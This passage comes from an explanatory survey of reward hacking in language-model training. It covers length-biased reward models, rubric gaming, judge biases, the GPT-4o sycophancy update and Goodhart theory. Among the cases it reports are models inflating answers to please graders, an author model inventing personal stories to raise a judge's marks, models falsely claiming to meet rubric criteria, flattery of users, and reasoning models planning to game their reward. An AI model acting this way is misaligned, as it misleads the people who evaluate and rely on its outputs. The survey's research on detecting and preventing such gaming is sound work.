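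Reinforcement learning against this reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate the effect of length from other changes, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length buckets and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. The overall reward rose by 0.82, but the average rise within buckets was 0.02, so about 98% of the improvement came from longer answers. Features other than length explained 27% of the gain on a set of synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the original answers were already close to the length limit.

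They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks at a target length L. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 117-token answer would earn 0.75. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the reward model was used. On the synthetic dialogues, the figures were 64% for the length reward and 63% for the reward model.

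Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may simply like long answers. They also tried taking the longest of eight answers from the original model. These were 141 tokens long, compared with 118 for the model trained on length, but won only 48% of the time. Training on length had therefore changed something besides length. They suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, which the original model would rarely write, and pushed the model towards adding description.

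Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, found that the benefit of rewarding length doesn't last. Their reward was the number of words divided by 100, with no target length, and they trained for up to 5,000 steps, compared with 400 for Singhal and colleagues. They used a large reward model, StarlingRM-34B, in place of human ratings. The StarlingRM-34B score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell steadily while the length reward kept climbing. Researchers have documented this pattern in detail for learned reward models. In the version trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, average length rose from 126 to 351 tokens, the measure of repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.05 to 0.32, and the share of sentences relevant to the question fell from 85.9% to 76.5%.

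Kim and Seo repaired the reward in three steps. They first multiplied it by the share of three-word sequences that are unique. The photosynthesis reply of 304 words earns 3.04 from length alone, but only 8 of its 302 three-word sequences are distinct, so the product is 0.08. A 304-word essay with 95% unique sequences would earn 2.89. Next they multiplied by a measure of relevance to the question, because a model can also add length with varied but irrelevant text. Finally, for questions with one correct answer, they replaced the length factor with similarity to a reference answer. With all three changes, the reward and StarlingRM's score rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with −0.66 for length alone.

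The length-only model also showed a weakness in the judges. Its answers contained repetition and irrelevant sentences, yet it scored 67.5 on Vicuna-Bench, where GPT-4 compares answers, against 50 for the model it started from.

### Subtracting length from a judge's verdict

In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, to produce a win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, show that a developer could easily inflate this rate by telling the model to give more detail. The baseline model scores 50% against its own ordinary answers, but it scored 64.3% when told to answer with as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

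Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability of a win is 1 / (1 + e^−z) and z is the sum of three terms:

- a term for the model's general quality relative to the baseline;
- a term for length, which is a coefficient times the hyperbolic tangent of the standardised difference in length, so that each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before;
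- a term for how hard the instruction is.

They then set the length term to zero and recompute the probability. Suppose the quality term is −0.3, the length coefficient is 1, the instruction term is 0, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so z is 0.46 and the model wins 61% of the time. Without the length term, z is −0.3 and the win rate is 43%, so the model was favored over the baseline only because its answer was longer.

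After the correction, the baseline model's scores ranged only from 41.9% (concise) to 51.6% (detailed). The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The models that dropped furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had tuned them, perhaps unintentionally, to a judge that gives long answers higher scores.

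The length correction could itself be gamed. A developer could cut short a model's answers to questions it handles badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' shortness. Dubois and colleagues therefore keep the length coefficient close to zero unless the data clearly support a larger value. More fundamentally, regression removes only biases that someone has thought to measure. It also treats the whole effect of length as an error, even though some questions deserve a longer answer.

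Balancing the training data by length has had mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the WebGPT reward model lost its preference for length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. The same method worked well on the Stack Exchange data, where it produced shorter answers than the original model's, and simulated annotators preferred them to those from ordinary training.

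### Essays edited to please a judge

A judge's score can diverge from human ratings even when no model is being trained. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, gave one language model two roles, author and judge. The judge read a college application essay, wrote feedback and marked the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. The author used the feedback and marks to rewrite the essay, and the judge marked the new version. They repeated this for five rounds on each of 23 human-written essays, which gave six versions of each essay, including the original.

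Pan and colleagues ran every essay under four conditions, in which the author and the judge could each see either one or three previous rounds. This produced 92 series each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also hired 23 native English speakers with humanities backgrounds to mark the essays against the same rubric. Three of them marked each version, and none saw two versions from the same series. For comparison, a fresh copy of the model also marked each version without seeing the conversation.

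With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human marks and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. The fresh copy's marks stayed close to the human marks. GPT-3.5 could therefore mark these essays roughly as people did, and something about taking part in the conversation inflated the judge's marks.

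One GPT-3.5 series, about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team, shows what the judge rewarded. The original essay averaged 5.8 across five categories, and the next five rounds averaged 7.6, 8.6, 8.0, 8.6 and 8.0. In the second round, the author reworded part of the opening and added two general sentences about trust and leadership at the end, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the third round, the author returned the essay unchanged and the average fell to 8.0, so some of the variation is noise.

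The GPT-4 example is worse in that the revisions added invented experiences. The original essay was a list of thoughts about happiness, and the judge's feedback repeatedly called for personal examples. The author model added a made-up lonely semester at college, and the average mark rose from 8.0 to 9.2. It then added a made-up best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, and the feedback included praise for the depth this story added. In a real application, these would be false claims in the applicant's name. The human raters could not tell that the stories were invented, so their marks would not reflect the problem either.

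Several conditions affected the size of the gap:

- **Shared history.** The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers.
- **Length of the shared history.** Three shared rounds produced a larger gap than one.
- **The model.** GPT-4's judge also gave inflated marks, but the human marks rose in the later rounds, so the two did not move in opposite directions.
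- **The criterion.** With GPT-3.5, human marks kept rising alongside the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. For the other criteria they levelled off after one round or eventually fell.

Pan and colleagues think that a shared history makes both roles misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes the changes that the judge wrongly rewards. This is a reasonable guess, but they never paired an author and a judge from different models, which would have tested it more directly. It is also odd that a judge with three rounds of history caused so little trouble when the author had seen only one. Still, the fresh copy's marks suggest an easy precaution for this kind of loop, which is to have a judge that hasn't seen the earlier drafts mark the final one.

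### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are still a proxy, even though they come from real people. OpenAI used them as a reward in an update to GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

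OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a new reward based on the thumbs data and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the thumbs reward, so how much it contributed is unknown.

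Three kinds of check failed to stop the release:

- **Automatic tests.** Results on OpenAI's standard test sets generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with users.** A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

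OpenAI relied on the numbers despite the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had gone into the reward. A model that had learned to collect approving clicks would be expected to do well on it. The same problem arises when ROUGE is both the reward and the evaluation metric, except that here people gave the scores.

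A thumbs-up also captures only how someone feels about one answer at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who gets an enthusiastic answer about a bad business plan may well click thumbs-up and regret it months later.

OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous model over about 24 hours. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or personality issues block a release, even when the user trial looks good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along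 with their known limitations.

### Rubrics that reward saying more

Developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, to train models on open-ended questions. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last gets a reward of 0.7. Splitting quality into parts should make judging easier, but a model can still game the reward if the judge gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet or the rubric leaves out something that matters.

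In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

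With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the model's new credit was false. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, support the panel's view. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

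The false credits fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35% the judge inferred something that wasn't in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

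A model can also learn to get credit for work it only claims to have done. In a training run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric score could not be used to distinguish between them. To check the effect of these claims, the researchers had a judge mark the answers again with instructions to ignore them and to quote the text that supports each point. Model judges have even given high scores to answers with no content.

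A stronger judge does not fix gaps in the rubric itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites figures from Mahmoud and colleagues for a model trained with the strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

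The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. Each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion, and it loses few or no points if it is wrong or irrelevant. Even a stock line about consulting a doctor can earn credit for safety. So the length bias that Singhal and colleagues found in reward models appears here too, and it can arise even if nobody prefers long answers.

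Researchers are trying fixes at different stages. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a model starts to exploit one and test whether a monitoring agent notices.

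Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They generate answers with the rubric in the model's prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs it closely tracked the panel's score. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, while that judge's own score continued to rise.

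Nearly all of this work uses stronger models in place of human raters. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare their panel with human graders, and found that the two agreed about as much as human graders agree with each other. This supports the panel's judgments on individual criteria, but it is weaker evidence of whether people would prefer the answers overall.

### Judges' taste for model-written text

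Using models to check models is risky if they share a bias that people don't. In a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4 chose between human-written and model-written texts. It picked the model-written version for 87–88% of product descriptions and 77% of scientific abstracts, according to *AI Research Briefs*. To check whether the model-written texts were better, the researchers had people make the same choices without knowing which texts a model had written. People showed a much weaker and less consistent preference for the model-written versions, Dataconomy reports.

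Models may share a preference for model-written text, though many accounts describe this as models favouring their own writing. If GPT-4 prefers GPT-4's text to a person's 80% of the time, and other models do so just as often, GPT-4 has no special preference for its own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compares these rates across writing and judging models and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

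Other recent results also point to a small effect. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers text from its own model family with how often judges from other families prefer the same text. The difference was +3.80 percentage points for Gemma, +2.63 for LLaMA and −2.78 for Qwen, which preferred its own family's text less often than the other judges did.

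Style makes self-preference in model judges hard to study, because a judge may recognise its own phrasing or just like it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no prose to recognise. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. This is a reason to hide authorship from model judges.

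Detecting a bias that all the judges share requires human ratings, because the bias cancels out when the judges are compared with each other. Hiding the author's identity or choosing a judge from another company won't remove it.

Models that score well on benchmarks can also fall short of human standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work and held them to the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met it, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

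## Why scores and human judgement come apart

Word counters, reward models and model judges all give high scores to some replies that people dislike, but for different reasons. The reason determines whether further optimisation improves replies less than the score suggests or makes them worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the possible reasons into four kinds. It uses "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

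### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals quality plus random error, the replies with the highest scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have errors that raised their scores. A reward model might score an essay on photosynthesis slightly higher or lower because of a turn of phrase that no reader would notice. The top scorer among 16 essays has probably benefited from some of these errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

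In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outputs into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. One cause is a proxy that is too simple. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better. It learns to reward length without limit because its training data has no examples where extra length makes an answer worse. Another cause is a change of regime, in which the proxy relates to the goal differently beyond some point. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. The likelihood bonus that made a small Qwen model repeat itself is similar, since a high average probability means something different once a text has begun to loop.

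Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length and quality are correlated. A developer who tells the model to write at length gets longer answers, but not necessarily more information. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions like this one. Gao and colleagues apply it more broadly, including to cases where a reward model selects long answers because length and quality share a cause.

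Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. In the traditional story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Reinforcement learning can create a similar incentive, because it rewards a model for whatever the grader scores highly. Gao and colleagues set adversarial Goodhart aside in 2022 because their models were too weak for it, but that is no longer safe to assume of models in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about its grader as reinforcement learning went on, and reasoning models trained on coding tasks wrote in their reasoning that they intended to game the reward.

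These kinds often occur together, and a single bad reply is rarely enough to tell which one caused it. But they can affect the curve of quality against optimisation strength very differently, as two small calculations show.

### Noise alone widens the gap but doesn't lower quality

Suppose that a model's replies to a prompt have proxy scores and human ratings that are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. Best-of-16 sampling draws 16 replies and picks the one with the highest proxy score.

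The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so best-of-16 raises the average proxy score by 1.77 standard deviations. If proxy score and quality are standardized and jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, a reply with proxy score z has an expected quality of 0.6z. Expected quality then rises by 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06, which leaves a gap of 0.71. With 100 replies, the average proxy score rises by 2.51 and expected quality by 1.50, for a gap of 1.00.

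The gap keeps growing, but quality also rises, because 0.6z always increases with z. Gao and colleagues prove this more generally for a proxy that equals normally distributed quality plus independent normal noise. Each extra point of proxy score raises expected quality by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points, where X is the quality and Z is the noise. That fraction is the square of the correlation, 0.36 here, and it can't be negative. Quality fell in their own experiments, so they concluded that this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation.

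*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to correct, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. A developer who knows that score and quality have a correlation of 0.6 can multiply the standardised score by 0.6 to predict quality without inflating it. But this doesn't change the ranking of the replies, so best-of-n still picks the same one.

Selection becomes less informative as it gets stricter. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that, for normal distributions, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring items shrinks very slowly towards zero. In the example above, it falls from 0.6 overall to 0.23 within the top 1% of replies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which extra optimisation is nearly useless but harmless.

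### A rare exploit can make quality fall

Now suppose 1% of the replies are exploits, each with a proxy score of 4 and a quality of −3, and the other 99% are the same as before.

The probability that n replies include no exploit is 0.99ⁿ. In that case, the winner's expected quality is 0.6 times the expected highest score, as in the first example. If there is at least one exploit, it almost certainly wins, because an ordinary reply scores above 4 only about three times in 100,000. Writing mₙ for the expected highest of n normal draws, expected quality is very nearly

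0.99ⁿ × 0.6 × mₙ − 3 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

For n = 16, this is 0.851 × 1.06 − 3 × 0.149, or 0.46.

| Replies drawn (n) | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected quality if there is none | Expected quality overall | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.06 | 0.46 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.50 | −1.35 | 3.45 |

Quality peaks at n = 8 and falls back to zero at around n = 35, while the proxy score keeps rising. Going from 16 replies to 100 adds only 0.44 to the quality of an ordinary winner, but it makes the batch four times as likely to contain an exploit, which is more than four points worse than an ordinary winner.

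Checking the proxy against human ratings beforehand would probably not have revealed this. Among ordinary replies, the correlation is 0.6 in both examples, and a sample of 50 replies has a 60% chance of containing no exploits. If exploits are included, the correlation over an unlimited sample is 0.43. That looks like a somewhat noisier proxy, but noise alone would never have made quality fall. A correlation averages over all replies, so it can't distinguish small errors spread everywhere from large errors in the few replies that selection will pick.

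Training on a proxy score can make outputs worse even when the score correlates strongly with human judgement. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each, and people would find them acceptable at rates of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, which gives a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability when weighted by probability. But the third output has the highest score, so a model trained hard enough on this proxy would produce it every time, and average acceptability would fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

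Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value (the winner's curse). They built a proxy that matched true quality except among the highest-scoring replies, where higher scores meant lower quality, and found the same rise and fall on 60,000 replies from a small model.

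They also state a theorem that expected quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, but they state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 for replies between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy, 1 again for the top one in a million, and 0 otherwise. Expected quality is then 0.49 for one reply, 0.92 for seven, nearly 0 for a thousand and nearly 1 for ten million. A developer who has found a peak therefore can't assume that a larger n won't do better. The theorem holds when quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

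Khalaf and colleagues hedge, either by choosing among the replies at random with probabilities that favour high scores, or by stopping at the number of replies at which quality peaks. Finding the right setting requires true quality ratings for a calibration sample large enough to contain the exploits. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of replies unlike the reward model's training data.

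### When a proxy can never mislead

A developer might want a stronger assurance that increasing the proxy can never lower quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is one example. A proxy is hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward.

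Their simplest example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot cleans some fixed set of rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

Language models sample their outputs at random, which makes the condition far stricter. Suppose a model can answer the photosynthesis prompt with an essay, a short paragraph or the repeated sentence. Their qualities are 10, 6 and 0, and their proxy scores are 10, 2 and 0, so the proxy ranks the three replies in the correct order. A model that always writes the short paragraph averages 6 on quality and 2 on the proxy. A model that writes the essay half the time and the repeated sentence half the time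 averages 5 on both. Moving from the first model to the second raises the proxy score and lowers quality, so the proxy is hackable.

To rule out every such case, the proxy must match the true quality in both the order of the replies and the spacing between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. For the three replies here, the first condition means that the proxy must be the true quality multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help. If the policies come from a finite list, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies differ in what they do.

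The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also requires the policy set to contain a small region in which every action probability can vary freely. A network with a fixed number of weights can't produce every combination of probabilities, so the theorem applies to real language models only approximately.

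A proxy can be hackable without ever being hacked. The theorem shows that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but not how much quality would be lost or whether training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. The definition even counts pairs in which nobody would find the better policy, such as Skalse and colleagues' example of a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change and gets a low score for it. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Nearly every proxy in use counts as hackable under it, including many that work well, so it is more useful to ask how large the errors are and how far optimisation goes.

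### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this can work depends on how often the proxy's error is enormous. The paper defines the proxy as quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

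Suppose training raises the probability of replies that score above t to 1/t and leaves the relative odds of all other replies unchanged. This adds at least about 1 to the average score, whatever t is. If the original distribution of scores had a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.082 nats for t = 100, 0.013 for t = 1,000 and 0.0017 for t = 10,000, so the same gain takes less divergence as t grows. If the original chance was e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is 0.94, 0.99 and 1.00 nats for the same values of t, so raising t doesn't reduce it.

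Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the original model. Such a policy behaves like the original model almost all the time but very occasionally produces a reply with an extremely high score. If quality is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can't change average quality by much, so the average score rises with essentially no improvement in quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although quality stays roughly where it started.

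They also have a positive result. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it has a large variance of 4 for replies within one standard deviation of average quality and is absent for all others. Very high scores then come mostly from mediocre replies with large positive errors, so expected quality stops rising. They put its limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the better replies within the mediocre band need less error to reach a given score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without the independence assumption.

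To check whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha, on tens of thousands of random token sequences and replies from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart is not a problem for those two models, although a better search might find worse sequences, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The theorem also doesn't establish that training would find the bad policies, which are only one family among many with high scores.

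Light tails aren't enough to keep a proxy safe, since Gao and colleagues saw quality decline under optimisation against ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality are dependent, so the features that inflate a reward model's score also tend to make replies worse. The exploits in the second worked example show this dependence. Their proxy score is only 4, which is nothing like a heavy tail, but the error occurs with very low quality.

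If thick-tailed errors did arise, a high correlation between proxy and quality would offer little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when independent errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, the correlation can turn negative among the top scorers, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. The limit is the top 14% at 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits correspond very roughly to choosing the best of 2, 7 and 100 replies in best-of-n sampling.

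A different penalty can close the loophole in KL. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence. This family of measures includes KL as a limiting case and penalises replies much more when they have become many times likelier than under the original model. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average proxy score can rise. Best-of-n is also fairly well controlled, since it can make no reply more than n times as likely as before.

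Because common reward models look light-tailed, the experiments used artificially heavy-tailed scores, made for instance by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while stronger Rényi penalties gave a steadier relationship between the two scores. The theorem bounds only the proxy score, so it doesn't guarantee that the replies improve.

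### Proxies that hold only near the original model

Skalse and colleagues require the proxy and the true reward to agree everywhere, which is more than any developer can check. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a proxy that correlates with true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which is what developers usually have. In language-model training, the base policy is the model before optimisation. They call it reward hacking when optimising for the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

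One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But the cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block ramps, so the correlation between speed and journey time in normal driving didn't show what would happen if cars did.

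For a chatbot that gives a single reply, their main theorem amounts to

quality gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the original model, and r is the correlation under that model. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (new probability / original probability − 1) over the optimised model's replies. KL is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the same replies, so it grows much more slowly when a reply goes from very rare to common.

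Best-of-n has a χ² divergence of n²/(2n − 1) − 1 when no two scores tie. In the first worked example, with r = 0.6 and n = 4, χ² is 1.29 and the proxy gain is 1.03. The guaranteed quality gain is (1.03 − √(0.64 × 1.29)) / 0.6, or about 0.20, compared with an actual gain of 0.62. From n = 8 the guaranteed gain is negative, so a developer who knew only the correlation could not be sure that quality would improve. Quality keeps rising in this example only because the variables are jointly normal, which the theorem doesn't assume.

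The theorem assumes that the optimised model never produces anything the original model couldn't, and that r is known. Estimating r requires true ratings, and as the exploit example showed, a modest sample can easily give 0.6 when the figure for all replies is 0.43. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that the bound does not guarantee that improvement is possible. If optimisation can't raise the right-hand side above zero, the safe choice is to keep the original model.

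In an RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The original model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, so nearly all the benefit came from having a penalty rather than from choosing χ² over KL. The choice of penalty may matter more for agents that take many steps, where a slight change in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy whose individual doses stayed close to the base policy's still drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, not only in its actions.

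*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues would call the proxy in the second worked example hackable before any optimisation. Khalaf and colleagues say that hacking occurs once quality passes its peak, so best-of-16 counts as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues would count best-of-100 as hacking but not best-of-16, because 0.46 is still better than the original −0.03. Two studies using different definitions could therefore report different amounts of reward hacking in the same model.

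### Will better proxies or more capable models remove the problem?

Proxies and models are both improving, but a better proxy can still fail when it is optimised hard enough. In the second worked example, a reward model that catches nine in ten exploits cuts their share of replies from 1% to 0.1%. Expected quality then peaks at around 50 replies instead of 8, and the peak is twice as high, at about 1.14. But at 1,000 replies, expected quality is about −1.1. The better reward model allows more optimisation before quality falls, and developers tend to use whatever room they have.

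Patching known exploits has the same limitation. Adding a missing term to a constraint checker fixes the omission, but any errors in the new term remain. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that gaming has persisted across generations of models because its cause is structural, not a series of bugs that developers can fix one at a time. Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs is more promising, because the training data then covers the region the policy has moved into. Gao and colleagues calculate that this should reduce the extremal part of the loss but not the regressional part. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against a set of plausible proxies, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that a policy can't rely on the flaws of just one.

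In theory, a more capable model may write fewer exploits and better ordinary answers, which moves the peak to the right, but it may also be better at finding whatever the proxy overrates. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often got higher proxy reward and lower true reward, sometimes with a sudden drop at a certain level of capability. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect when they compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, whose quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but even the strongest had a gap.

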